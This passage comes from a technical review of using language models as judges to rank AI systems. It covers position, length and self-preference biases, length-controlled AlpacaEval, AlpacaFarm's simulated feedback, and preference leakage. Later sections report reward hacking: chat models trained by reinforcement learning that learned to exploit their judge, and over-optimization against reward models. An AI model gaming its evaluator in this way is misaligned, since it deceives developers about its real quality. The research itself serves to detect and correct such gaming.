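The choice of instructions had a larger effect than either of the usual ways of combining verdicts. In a comparison by Gao and colleagues, Arena Hard gave higher correlations with the human ranking than the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval in 43 of 48 combinations. They write that it always did, but their table has five exceptions, all with Llama-3.1-70B or Mixtral scoring single answers. With plain comparisons, Qwen-2.5-72B had a correlation of 0.49 on AlpacaEval and 0.84 on Arena Hard.

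Harder instructions probably help because good systems give similar answers to easy ones. But the human reference was the general Chatbot Arena ranking, and Arena Hard's instructions were selected from user requests. The result supports using instructions that resemble those behind the human reference. It doesn't show that Arena Hard would suit a developer whose users ask for something else, such as summaries of medical notes.

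For a fixed number of verdicts, Gao and colleagues recommend using more instructions rather than more comparisons per instruction. In their resampling, the correlation fell as they divided the same number of verdicts among fewer instructions.

The way of combining verdicts mattered least. Gera and colleagues compared averages, medians, win rates and Bradley–Terry strengths and found no significant difference.

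Single scores from weaker judges are an exception, because these judges give most answers nearly the same score and the averages hardly separate the systems. Instead of averaging, Gao and colleagues compared two systems' scores on each instruction and counted wins. This raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.88 for Llama-3.1-70B on AlpacaEval but lowered it from 0.67 to 0.27 for Mixtral on Arena Hard, so it does not reliably help.

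### Choosing a judge by its accuracy on single pairs

Public benchmarks for judges mostly test single pairs of answers. RewardBench, for example, measures how often a judge picks the better answer when the right choice is known. Gera and colleagues compared their results with RewardBench and found that judges that did better on single pairs were not always better at ranking. They add that some reward models may be tuned to RewardBench, which would weaken the connection between the two.

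Gao and colleagues' test on the AlpacaFarm verdicts avoids that problem, because it used the same answers to measure judges on single pairs and on ranking systems, and still got two quite different orders of judges. The order by how well they ranked the AlpacaFarm systems was very similar to their order on Chatbot Arena, although the systems and instructions were different. Skill at ranking one set of systems therefore seems to be a better guide to skill at ranking another than skill on single pairs is. The evidence covers twelve judges, several of them so weak that any test would put them last, so it may not help with a choice between two good ones.

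### Panels of judges

Since any one judge may be unsuitable, it seems sensible to have several vote. This argument goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If nine judges are each right 70% of the time on a two-way choice, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. Kohli cites a 2024 paper by Verga and colleagues in which panels of smaller models from different families did better than single large judges on six datasets.

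The weak point is independence. Kohli measured it with nine judges from seven model families, on tasks where 100 people had labelled every item. For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors. With *k* judges and an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

*n*ₑ = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation on the first task was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 votes. By the same formula, no number of additional judges with this correlation could take the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

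| Task | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Expected if independent | Effective votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inference, first collection (MNLI) | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 2.2 |
| Inference, second collection (SNLI) | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 2.5 |
| Choosing the better chatbot answer (RewardBench) | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% | 2.0 |

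The panel never clearly beat its best member and usually did worse. Mixing providers did not help much. Errors were only slightly more correlated between two models from the same developer than between two from different developers, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 items in the first task, they were wrong on 9% of the items.

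But comparing panels with the best single judge is unfair to panels in one respect, as Kohli partly acknowledges, because nobody knows which judge is best without human labels. Using a panel protects against a bad choice of judge but means giving up the best one. On the first task, the panel was right 72.0% of the time, 4.5 points more than the 67.5% expected from a judge picked at random. Similarly, Han and Kim's five-judge majority had a tau of 0.78, above the five judges' average of 0.66 but below the 0.89 of the two best judges.

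Kohli's figures are for single verdicts, but a ranking draws on hundreds of instructions, so random errors cancel even with one judge. A panel can also cancel biases for or against particular systems, but only if the judges' biases run in different directions. The last row of the provider table shows both outcomes. The judges' errors on Anthropic's systems ranged from −11 to +24.5 points and averaged only +4. All five judges underrated Alibaba's and Mistral's systems, so the average error was still about −12 points.

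Giving the better judges more weight does not solve this. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy, and also tried a standard method that estimates error rates without labels. The best stable result closed 11% of the gap between the majority vote's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) applies a related approach to rankings, using 20 judges of mixed quality and a statistical model that allows for systematic differences among them. Such a model can reduce the influence of an odd judge like Luna, but without human labels it cannot detect an error that all the judges make.

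### An order for the decisions

The order of these choices matters because they affect one another. The instructions come first because they determine what the ranking measures, and a judge that does well on one set of instructions may do badly on another. The judge and the scoring format come next and are chosen together, because the best format depends on the judge. The method for combining verdicts can be chosen last.

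1. Collect instructions that resemble what users will ask, and spend the budget on more of them before paying for repeated comparisons.
2. List a few candidate judges from different providers, including cheap ones. Leave out models from the developer of any system in the comparison where possible.
3. Pair each candidate with one or two formats. Plain comparisons with a reference system, in both orders, are a reasonable default, and single scores are an alternative for strong judges.
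4. Test these combinations on a small set of human verdicts, by how well they order systems and not only by how often they pick the same answer.
5. Fix the judge, the format and the prompt before looking at the ranking of the new methods. Ten models in four formats give 40 possible rankings, and a developer who sees them all can easily find one that favours the preferred method.
6. Run a second judge from another provider on the same answers. The whole of Han and Kim's judging, with 50,000 replies in the main study, cost about $157, so the extra expense is small. Treat pairs on which the two judges disagree as undecided until people have compared them.
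7. Combine the verdicts as win rates, or with the Bradley–Terry model if the systems have faced different opponents.

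## Biases that favour some systems over others

Judges rank the same answers differently partly because they respond to things that have little to do with quality, such as an answer's place in the prompt, its length, its layout and the model that wrote it. A bias like this reverses two systems only if the advantage it gives the worse one is larger than the gap between them. For any one feature, the effect on a system's win rate is roughly

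shift in win rate = (judge's preference for the feature − people's preference for it) × (how much more often the system has the feature than the reference system)

A judge's bias distorts the ranking when the judge rewards a feature more or less than people do and some systems have that feature more often than others. If people share the judge's preference, win rates don't shift. If every system has the feature equally often, all win rates shift by the same amount, so the win rates are wrong but the systems stay in the correct order.

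### Order of presentation

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly judges favour one position. The judges came from four families of open-weight models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) and compared answers from the same families to 194 instructions, always in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. The first answer won 77.8% of the time. Swapping the answers changed the winner for 55.4% of the pairs overall, ranging from 42.1% with Qwen as judge to 78.8% with Gemma.

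Random error alone can't make a judge's verdicts conflict in more than 50% of pairs when the answers are swapped. If the judge picks a particular answer with probability *p* in either order, its two verdicts conflict with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half. If it instead picks whichever answer comes first with probability *q*, regardless of content, they conflict with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Gemma's rate of 78.8% fits a *q* of about 0.88, so its verdicts depended mostly on the order.

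Order bias can change win rates without changing the ranking. Suppose a judge automatically picks the first answer in 30% of comparisons and judges the rest on content. On content alone, two systems would have win rates of 40% and 50% against a reference system. If the developer always puts the reference system's answer second, those rates rise to 58% and 65%, but the two systems stay in the right order. The ranking can be wrong when every system is compared with every other and the developer lists them alphabetically, because systems with names early in the alphabet then come first in most of their comparisons.

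Randomizing the order solves this, because each system then comes first about half the time. The two systems now score 43% and 50%. The bias no longer favours either one, but it still shrinks the gap between them from ten points to seven, as random error would. Over 805 instructions, the share of comparisons in which a system comes first typically differs from half by 1.8 points by chance, which changes this judge's win rates by about half a point.

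Running every pair in both orders removes that imbalance too. If conflicting verdicts count as ties, worth half a win each, the expected win rates are again 43% and 50%. This takes twice as many calls to the judge, and a developer who has more instructions available may get a more precise estimate by using the extra calls on those instead. For a system with win rate *m*, the variance per instruction is *m*(1 − *m*) with one random order and *m*(1 − *m*) − *t*/4 with both orders, where *t* is the share of ties. For win rates near 50%, running both orders is therefore more precise than running one random order on twice as many instructions only if the judge gives conflicting verdicts on more than about half of the pairs. Han and Kim's judges did so on 11% to 22%. If the set of instructions is fixed, running both orders is still better, and it also shows how consistent the judge is.

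Counting conflicts as ties also discards any real preference the judge had on those pairs. In Awuni and colleagues' data, the judges favoured their own model family by 6.7 points over all pairs and by 21.1 points over the pairs with consistent verdicts. Counting conflicts as ties would shrink a real difference in quality in the same way. The researchers warn, however, that the consistent pairs are a skewed selection, with many more from Qwen than from Gemma.

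How ties are counted can even change which of two systems ranks higher. Suppose system A wins 30 of 100 comparisons, loses 10 and ties 60, while system B wins 62 and loses 38. B leads by 62% to 60% if a tie counts as half a win, but A leads by 75% to 62% if ties are excluded. Which order matches people's preferences depends on what they would choose in A's 60 tied comparisons, and the judge's verdicts don't show that.

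### Preferences that people share

AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers chose the longer answer 62% of the time and its judges 64%. For answers with lists, the figures were 69% and 63%.

These preferences are strong, but they did little harm to AlpacaFarm's ranking because people and judges shared them. If two systems give answers that are equally good in substance but one writes more, people will tend to prefer the longer answers, which raises that system's human win rate. A judge with the same preference raises the win rate by about the same amount and reproduces the human order, while one that ignored length would get the order wrong by this standard, even if its verdicts were fairer.

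Suppose a system uses lists in half of its answers and the reference system never does. If judges favoured lists six points less than people do, the system's judged win rate would be about three points lower. That is enough to change the order only of systems with similar scores. Even if people and judges choose longer answers equally often, that doesn't prove they share a preference, since people might choose them for their detail and a judge might choose them for their padding.

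The useful measure of a judge's bias is the difference between its preferences and people's on the same pairs. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of judge models, reports length bias as the judge's preference for the longer answer minus people's preference for it. It also records how often a judge picks the longer answer when people called a tie.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three of the four judges it compared, but not in Skywork. If the human evaluators prefer long answers, a developer who chooses a judge like Skywork for its neutrality might get a ranking further from the human one.

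Rewriting experiments show that layout can easily change a single verdict. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) describes a preprint by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University in which GPT-4o changed its choice in 39.4% of cases after they rewrote answers as comprehensive lists. Changing the length reversed 36.6% of its choices in separate tests. The effect on a ranking depends on how often people would also have changed their choices, and rewriting an answer as a "comprehensive" list may add content as well as bullet points.

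### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval, the leaderboard that grew out of AlpacaFarm, randomized the order of answers from the start but didn't correct for length, because the crowdworkers had shown a similar bias. Developers then began to compete on the leaderboard. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that a system could exploit the judge's preference for longer answers in ways that would probably not have worked on people. Both factors in the formula above had grown.

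Their correction starts from a question about a case that never happened: what would a system's win rate be if its answers were as long as the reference system's? Nobody shortens any answers. Instead, a regression predicts the judge's verdicts from three things, and the researchers then set the effect of length to zero. AlpacaEval's reference system is fixed (a version of GPT-4 Turbo), so the regression for one system simplifies to

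P(judge prefers the system) = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(Δ/σ) + ψ · γₓ)

where logistic(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability.

- θ is the system's general strength relative to the reference.
- Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, σ is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect for this system. The tanh function flattens out, so a second standard deviation of extra length adds only about a quarter as much as the first.
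- γₓ is the difficulty of instruction *x* for the reference system, and ψ sets how much the system's results vary with it.

With the length term removed, the corrected win rate is the average over the 805 instructions:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic(θ + ψ · γₓ)

The researchers estimate the difficulties once, using all the systems, and fit the other three numbers separately for each system, so adding a system to the leaderboard doesn't change the existing scores. The corrected score still behaves like a win rate, in that the reference gets 50% against itself.

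The regression also includes a weak penalty on large values of the length coefficient φ. Otherwise, a developer could raise the system's score by cutting off its answers to the instructions it handles badly. Its bad answers would then also be its short ones, so the regression would attribute the losses to length and the correction would raise the score. The penalty makes the regression attribute poor results to the system's strength before attributing them to length.

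Dubois and colleagues tested the length correction by asking the same models to be as concise or as detailed as possible. Each cell shows the raw win rate followed by the length-controlled win rate, in per cent.

| Model | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
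| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |

Across the models tested, the correction reduced the relative spread between the three versions from 25% to 10%. It worked almost perfectly for Mixtral but much less well for Claude 2.1, which gained five points when told to be detailed and matched the standard GPT-4. Part of that gain may be deserved, since more detailed answers may also be more helpful. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a paper from Meta and New York University, noted that it was not yet clear whether models could still game the corrected score. Claude's gain suggests that they can, to some extent.

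The length correction changed many win rates on the leaderboard but fewer ranks. Claude 3 Opus rose from 29.0% to 40.4% and Qwen1.5-72B from 26.5% to 36.6%, so Opus stayed ahead. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters compared with 2,049 for the reference system, climbed 20 places. Open models trained with human feedback lost the most places. This fits the suspicion that their developers had benefited from the length bias, but it doesn't prove they did so deliberately.

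Removing the judge's length bias raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 systems. The typical (root-mean-square) distance between a system's two ranks fell from about 3.8 places to 2.2. The improvement narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07). It still suggests that the judge favoured length more than Arena voters did. Those voters could reward length too, so removing a bias no stronger than theirs should have lowered the correlation.

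In *Does Style Matter?* (August 2024), LMArena, the team behind Chatbot Arena, found that its human ranking also changed when it corrected the votes for length and formatting. A judge's correlation with Chatbot Arena therefore depends on which ranking the researcher uses. Developers should compare a corrected judge with a human ranking that reflects what they want to measure.

### When a correction helps and when it hurts

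The regression measures how much length affects the judge, but not whether the extra length was useful. In an invented example that ignores instruction difficulty, system K writes answers as long as the reference system's, while L's are typically one standard deviation longer. The fitted values are θ = 0.08 for K, and θ = −0.2 and φ = 0.8 for L. L's raw win rate is then logistic(−0.2 + 0.8 × 0.76), or 60%, and its length-controlled win rate is logistic(−0.2), or 45%.

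| System | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, if L's extra text is padding | People, if L's extra text is useful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K | 52% | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| L | 60% | 45% | 45% | 60% |

If system L's answers are longer because they repeat themselves, and people see no value in the repetition, correcting for length restores the human order, with system K first. If they are longer because they include worked steps that users need, the raw ranking was right, and the correction removes a real difference in quality and puts the worse system first. The judge's verdicts and the regression are identical in both cases, so human verdicts are needed to tell which case applies.

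Another approach is to state the wanted length in the instruction. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* did this for 802 of the AlpacaEval instructions, setting each limit at the length of the shortest of three strong models' answers. Answers over the limit lost automatically, and a judge compared the rest with that shortest answer. GPT-4 Turbo broke the limit on nearly half of the instructions. Claude 3 Opus trailed GPT-4 Turbo by 40.5% to 50% on the length-controlled leaderboard but led it by 32.9% to 29.9% in this test. Stating a limit avoids having to estimate how an answer would have scored at another length, but the result measures compliance with the limit as well as quality, so the method suits products that restrict length.

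The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval was still used as a benchmark in 2026, and Awuni and colleagues used its top ten in May of that year as their example of a leaderboard where neighbouring systems have close scores. Chatbot Arena now combines automatic scores with human ones. In July 2026, Arena (formerly LMArena) introduced AutoEval, which gives new models a provisional rating while human votes accumulate. A developer running their own comparison can easily compute both the raw and length-controlled rankings from the same verdicts. Any pair of systems whose order differs between the two rankings needs a human check.

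### Own answers and those of related models

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) prompted much of the later research on judges that favour their own answers. It starts from cases in which a model scores its own texts higher than others that people consider equally good. GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own texts from those of other models and people with better than chance accuracy. As fine-tuning made models better at this, their preference for their own texts rose in proportion.

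Newer judges also favour their own responses. Arena reported in *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (30 September 2026) that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people prefer them. If people picked a model's answers in 40% of comparisons, a 70% increase would mean that the model picked its own answers in 68%. This measure uses people's choices as the baseline, so a strong model doesn't look biased merely for writing answers that people also like.

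Leaving out the judge's own answers doesn't solve the problem if it also favours its relatives. The judges in Awuni and colleagues' study never saw their own answers, only those of other models from their family. The obvious way to measure favouritism is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, where support is the share of comparisons won, with ties as half. But a judge from the family with the best answers will then look biased even if it is fair. The researchers instead compared different judges on the same family's answers:

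lift for family *f* = support from *f*'s own judge − average support from the other three judges

| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Lift | Lift by the obvious measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16.0 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

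The Qwen and Yi judges favour their own families equally. The obvious measure makes Qwen look very biased and Yi unbiased because Qwen's answers are better and Yi's are worse. The average lift of 6.7 points depends on the choice of judges and fell to 3.7 points without the Qwen judge, but it stayed positive in every variation the researchers tried.

Whether such a lift changes the ranking depends on which other judges are used. Judges from other families put Llama 5.0 points ahead of Gemma and Gemma 3.8 points ahead of Yi. Gemma's and Yi's lifts are larger than these gaps, so either judge used alone could move its own family up a place. With one judge from each family, the averages are 56% for Qwen, 52% for Llama, 48% for Gemma and 44% for Yi, which is the same order as without any related judges.

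Systems on real leaderboards often score closer together. In the top ten of length-controlled AlpacaEval, the median gap between neighbours was 1.09 points, and eight of the nine gaps were smaller than 6.7 points. AlpacaEval's judge also runs on GPT-4 Turbo, the model that wrote the reference answers. If the judge favoured only those answers, every other system would lose a similar amount and their order would stay the same. If it also favours other versions of GPT-4, those versions lose less than Claude or Qwen do, and the order may change.

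Not every study finds a large family effect. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters judge the same stories. The judge's character shifted its scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories from their own family or character.

### Bias or better judgment

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. In that case, correcting for self-preference would remove a real quality difference, as the length correction did with L's useful detail. Researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge to distinguish bias from a preference for better answers.

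Human ratings are the natural standard for a judge meant to predict human preference. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared nine judges' scores with expert human ratings of more than 5,000 answers. After adjusting for the experts' ratings of quality, it found that some judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, overrated their own answers and those of related models. *PRIMEAPE* measures how far a judge's preference for a related model exceeds the preference in the human labels, then subtracts the same excess for six unrelated judges. Without the subtraction, a style that all judges overrate could look like self-preference in a judge that writes that way. The result was positive for most combinations of judge and criterion.

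Tasks with a correct answer allow a stricter test of self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used such tasks because earlier studies had relied mainly on subjective ones, where nobody can prove that the judge's favourite is worse. The study found that some self-preference reflects answers that really are better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues) used trusted "gold" judgments as a stand-in for quality, for the same reason.

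Even when the correct answers are known, a judge's mistakes can be misread as self-preference. A model that gets a question wrong may also fail to recognize other models' wrong answers to it, and will then vote for its own wrong answer without favouring it for being its own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore compared how often a judge picks its own wrong answer with how often it picks another model's wrong answer. With this baseline, only 51% of the earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant.

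Other judges can also serve as the standard, which is cheap but riskier. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did this for answers to medical questions, and every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges ranked that same answer. But if a judge were the only model able to follow a difficult diagnosis, its higher ranking would be correct and the outside judges' average would be wrong. Awuni and colleagues guarded against this with human labels. Two annotators agreed on 266 of 400 pairs, and adding their verdicts to the analysis only moved the coefficient for the family effect from 0.370 to 0.382. If a difference in quality explained the effect, the coefficient should have shrunk. The annotators often disagreed, though, so they could have missed smaller differences in quality.

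Part of the remaining preference may come from familiarity. In that study, a word fragment in a related model's answer was about twice as probable to the judge as one in an unrelated model's answer. Adjusting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%. The researchers don't claim that familiarity causes the preference, since good writing may also be easier to predict. But familiarity would explain why the usual precaution, hiding the models' names, does so little. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, hiding them removed only about 8% of the bias, because the wording of the answers stayed the same.

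How far a judge's scores differ from people's matters more for ranking agreement than why they differ. A judge that overrates its own answers by eight points will rank them higher than people would, whether the reason is familiarity, a shared style or an error it can't detect. If a developer can't avoid using a related judge, people should first check the pairs that include the related system.

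## Methods trained on the judge's own preferences

A judge's bias does more damage when a method trains on the judge's verdicts, because training then rewards whatever the judge prefers. In AlpacaFarm's simulated run, the judges rated PPO ten points above SFT 10k, the fine-tuned model it started from. People who rated the same two models found no improvement.

| Model | Verdicts used in training | Win rate with the judges | Win rate with people |
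| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT 10k | none | 36.7% | 44% |
| PPO | AlpacaFarm's training pool | 46.8% | 43% |
| PPO | one GPT-4 prompt | not reported | 50% |
| PPO | crowdworkers | not reported | 55% |

Each human win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the simulated PPO model's real gain was between about −6 and +4 points. This rules out the ten-point gain measured with the judges.

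The crowdworkers usually preferred longer answers, so length doesn't explain why people were unimpressed. PPO models from the simulated run wrote 638 characters on average after 20 training steps and 863 after 80, compared with 278 for SFT 10k. But Dubois and colleagues saw invented facts in the longer answers, whether PPO had trained on simulated or human feedback.

### Why the order of methods held

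AlpacaFarm ran its comparison once with simulated feedback and once with human feedback, and each time the same kind of rater provided the training verdicts and evaluated the results. PPO came first in both runs because it is good at raising a reward model's score, regardless of whose preferences that model has learned. Its ranking therefore carried over from simulation to human feedback. Whether people like the finished model also depends on whose preferences it learned, and those differed between the runs.

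A developer could therefore have used AlpacaFarm to choose PPO, but would have had to run PPO again on human verdicts to get a model that people preferred. We don't know how people would have ranked the simulated versions of the other methods, because Dubois and colleagues report this test only for PPO.

Part of PPO's shortfall came from the noise that AlpacaFarm adds to its training verdicts. PPO trained on verdicts from a single, consistent GPT-4 prompt won 50% of its comparisons when people judged them, so cleaner verdicts recovered seven of the twelve points between the versions trained on simulated and human verdicts. The remaining five points are only just statistically significant. Dubois and colleagues describe a trade-off between faithfulness and performance, in which the noisy simulator better predicts the results of an experiment with people but produces worse models when used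 for training.

### The over-optimization experiment

AlpacaFarm needed the noise because verdicts from the GPT-4 prompt led to the wrong conclusion about how far to train. AlpacaFarm trained separate reward models on verdicts from the crowdworkers, the training pool and the GPT-4 prompt. It then optimized increasingly hard against each reward model, with more PPO steps or more candidate answers for best-of-*n* and expert iteration. At each stage, it compared the average reward-model score with the win rate from the same kind of rater.

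When preferences came from crowdworkers or the training pool, the win rate rose with the reward-model score up to a point and then fell, but with the GPT-4 prompt it never fell. A developer who relied on that prompt would have optimized for too long and chosen best-of-1,024, which came out far ahead of PPO with it. With human feedback, PPO was ahead, and best-of-16 did as well as best-of-1,024, with a win rate of about 51%.

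The pool with a quarter of its verdicts reversed ranked the methods correctly, even though it agreed with people less often on single pairs than the GPT-4 prompt did. Individual GPT-4 prompts matched the human majority on up to 68% of pairs, while the whole pool matched it on 65% before any verdicts were reversed. Reversing a quarter of them would lower that to 0.75 × 65% + 0.25 × 35%, or about 58%.

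Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistent verdicts produce a less accurate reward model. Picking the highest-scoring answer then selects for the reward model's mistakes as well as for quality. This doesn't necessarily make quality fall. If quality and error were both normally distributed and the score had a correlation of 0.5 with quality, best-of-16 would raise quality by about 0.9 standard deviations and best-of-1,024 by about 1.6. For quality to fall, mistakes must become more common or more serious among the highest-scoring answers. That is plausible because heavy optimization produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from.

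### Whether random flips imitate people

In a separate experiment, the researchers removed the parts of the noise one at a time. The table shows the results alongside how often each source's verdicts disagreed with its majority verdict.

| Source of training verdicts | Disagreement with own majority | Did the win rate eventually fall? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crowdworkers | 35% | yes |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 10% | no |
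| Thirteen annotators | 26% | no |
| One GPT-4 prompt, 25% of verdicts flipped | not reported | apparently, but less |
| Thirteen annotators, 25% of verdicts flipped | 43% | yes |

Using many different annotators was not enough, and most of the effect came from the random flips. The researchers tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate at which the win rate fell.

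The flips probably don't reproduce human disagreement very well. People tend to disagree about answers of similar quality, whereas a random flip is just as likely to reverse the verdict on an obvious pair. The flip rate is also too high. If all pairs are equally difficult and the pool's verdicts start with 26% disagreement, flipping 25% of them should raise disagreement to 43%, exactly as AlpacaFarm measured. Under the same assumptions, flipping only about 12% would match the crowdworkers' 35%. Flipping 17.5% would give about 39%, already more than the crowdworkers, yet the win rate did not fall at that setting.

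So the human curve probably had some cause besides random inconsistency. The reward model may have made different mistakes when it learned from people, for instance because individual workers had consistent tastes. But these are small differences between single experiments, and another training run might have shown a fall at 17.5%.

The choice of flip rate also affects how much the 0.98 ranking correlation proves. Dubois and colleagues chose the noise to reproduce a pattern they had seen in human data, and without it the simulation ranked PPO and best-of-1,024 in the wrong order. The agreement on those two methods is therefore not a fully independent test of the simulator. Anyone applying the same 25% flip rate to another base model, or to a pool of newer judges, would need human data to check that the rate was still right.

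### Settings that did not carry over

The noise may be one reason why PPO needed a penalty ten times weaker in simulation than with human feedback. The penalty's weight is β in the quantity that PPO maximizes:

reward-model score − β × log(probability of the answer under the new model / its probability under the starting model)

The right β depends on the scale of the scores, and noise reduces that scale. When a quarter of verdicts are randomly reversed, no answer can be preferred by odds of more than 3 to 1, which limits the true score difference in the Bradley–Terry model to log 3, or 1.1. Without reversals, an answer that 95% of people prefer would score higher by log 19, or 2.9. This could explain a factor of about three in β, but not ten. Dubois and colleagues add that the right penalty also depends on when training stops.

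The best stopping point transferred better from simulation to human feedback. PPO peaked after 40 to 80 of its 390 steps in both, so a developer can use the noisy simulator to estimate roughly how long to train.

### Agreement on fixed answers is a poor guide to training

A judge that agrees well with the standard on a fixed set of answers can still be a bad one to train on. AlpacaFarm's GPT-4 prompt is one example, and Liu, Yu and colleagues found others in a more controlled experiment, described in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, instead of people as the standard. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges reasoned before giving a score, while others gave it directly. They then used each small judge to train chat models by reinforcement learning, and had gpt-oss-120b score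 the chat models on 1,000 new instructions.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the standard (Krippendorff's alpha) | Standard's score as training continued |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, direct | 0.88 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, direct, with written criteria | 0.90 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning | 0.86 | kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 0.89 | kept rising |

Agreement did not reliably predict which judges would succeed, since the judge with the highest agreement failed and the one with the lowest seemed to succeed. The training judges' own scores did not predict this either, because they approached the maximum in nearly every case.

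The chat models' scores rose, but a model can score highly by pleasing the judge without being more useful. Liu and colleagues read over 100 answers from one of the high-scoring models and concluded that it had learned to exploit the judge. GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training, also overrated this model, ranking it above several much stronger systems on a public benchmark with different instructions.

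The scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps, then climbed quickly, so a short trial run would not have revealed the problem. A developer who compared methods only by final score would have ranked the exploiting model near the top.

### Training on answers that the judge wrote

Judges can also influence training by writing the example answers. Developers often fine-tune a small model (the student) on a large model's answers, then use the large model as the judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this favours the student.

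One study had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B, the "student", on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another. On AlpacaEval's instructions, GPT-4o preferred its own student to Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons, but when Gemini judged the same pairs, GPT-4o's student won only 36.8%. Each judge ranked its own student first, so the winner depended on which model was judging.

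The preference leakage score summarizes this disagreement. GPT-4o's student had an average win rate of 45.95% over the two judges, and the 55.1% it received from GPT-4o is 19.9% higher. The same calculation gives 16.9% for Gemini's student, and the score is the average of the two, 18.4%. For students of similar quality, the score is roughly the gap in points between the two judges' win rates. The table shows the score for students of GPT-4o and Gemini, averaged over two sets of instructions.

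| How the student learned | Relation of the judge to the source | Leakage score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| fine-tuning on answers | the judge wrote them | 23.6% |
| fine-tuning on answers | an earlier student of the judge wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| fine-tuning on answers | a model from the judge's own series wrote them | 8.9% |
| fine-tuning on answers | a model from another series of the judge's family wrote them | 2.8% |
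| DPO on verdicts | the judge gave the verdicts | 5.2% |
| four examples in the prompt, no training | the judge wrote the examples | −2.7% |

DPO is the closest of these to AlpacaFarm's other methods, since the student learns from the judge's choices between answers and not from the judge's own writing. DPO's low score suggests that a student picks up more of the judge's style by imitating its answers than by learning from its choices. The score doesn't show that training on those choices is safe, because it compares two judges with each other and can't detect any preference that both judges share and people don't.

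Li and colleagues' results depend heavily on one model, Gemini, although they call the problem pervasive. Every pairing with Gemini had a high score, from 16.4% to 27.9% in the main experiment. The pairing of GPT-4o with Llama scored −0.1% with Mistral as the student and 1.7% with the larger Qwen 2.5 14B. Three human annotators also compared the students on 100 questions. Gemini favoured its own students most relative to the annotators' choices, and Llama favoured its own least.

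Style seems to account for much of the preference. When another model rewrote the answers to remove differences in style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognize their students' answers, although a small classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Telling a judge to be impartial is therefore unlikely to help much. On pairs with human labels, the measured bias was about the same with such an instruction (18.3) as without it (17.8).

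Leakage increased steadily with the share of judge-written answers in the training data, and there was no clear level below which it vanished. Many developers don't publish where their training data came from, so it can be hard to tell whether a system was trained on a judge's answers.

### When a different judge is not different enough

Machine translation researchers have tested the obvious remedy of evaluating with a different scorer from the one used in development. Many translation systems generate several candidates and use an automatic metric to choose among them, much as best-of-*n* does with a reward model. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) studied how this selection affects evaluation, and they call the problem metric interference.

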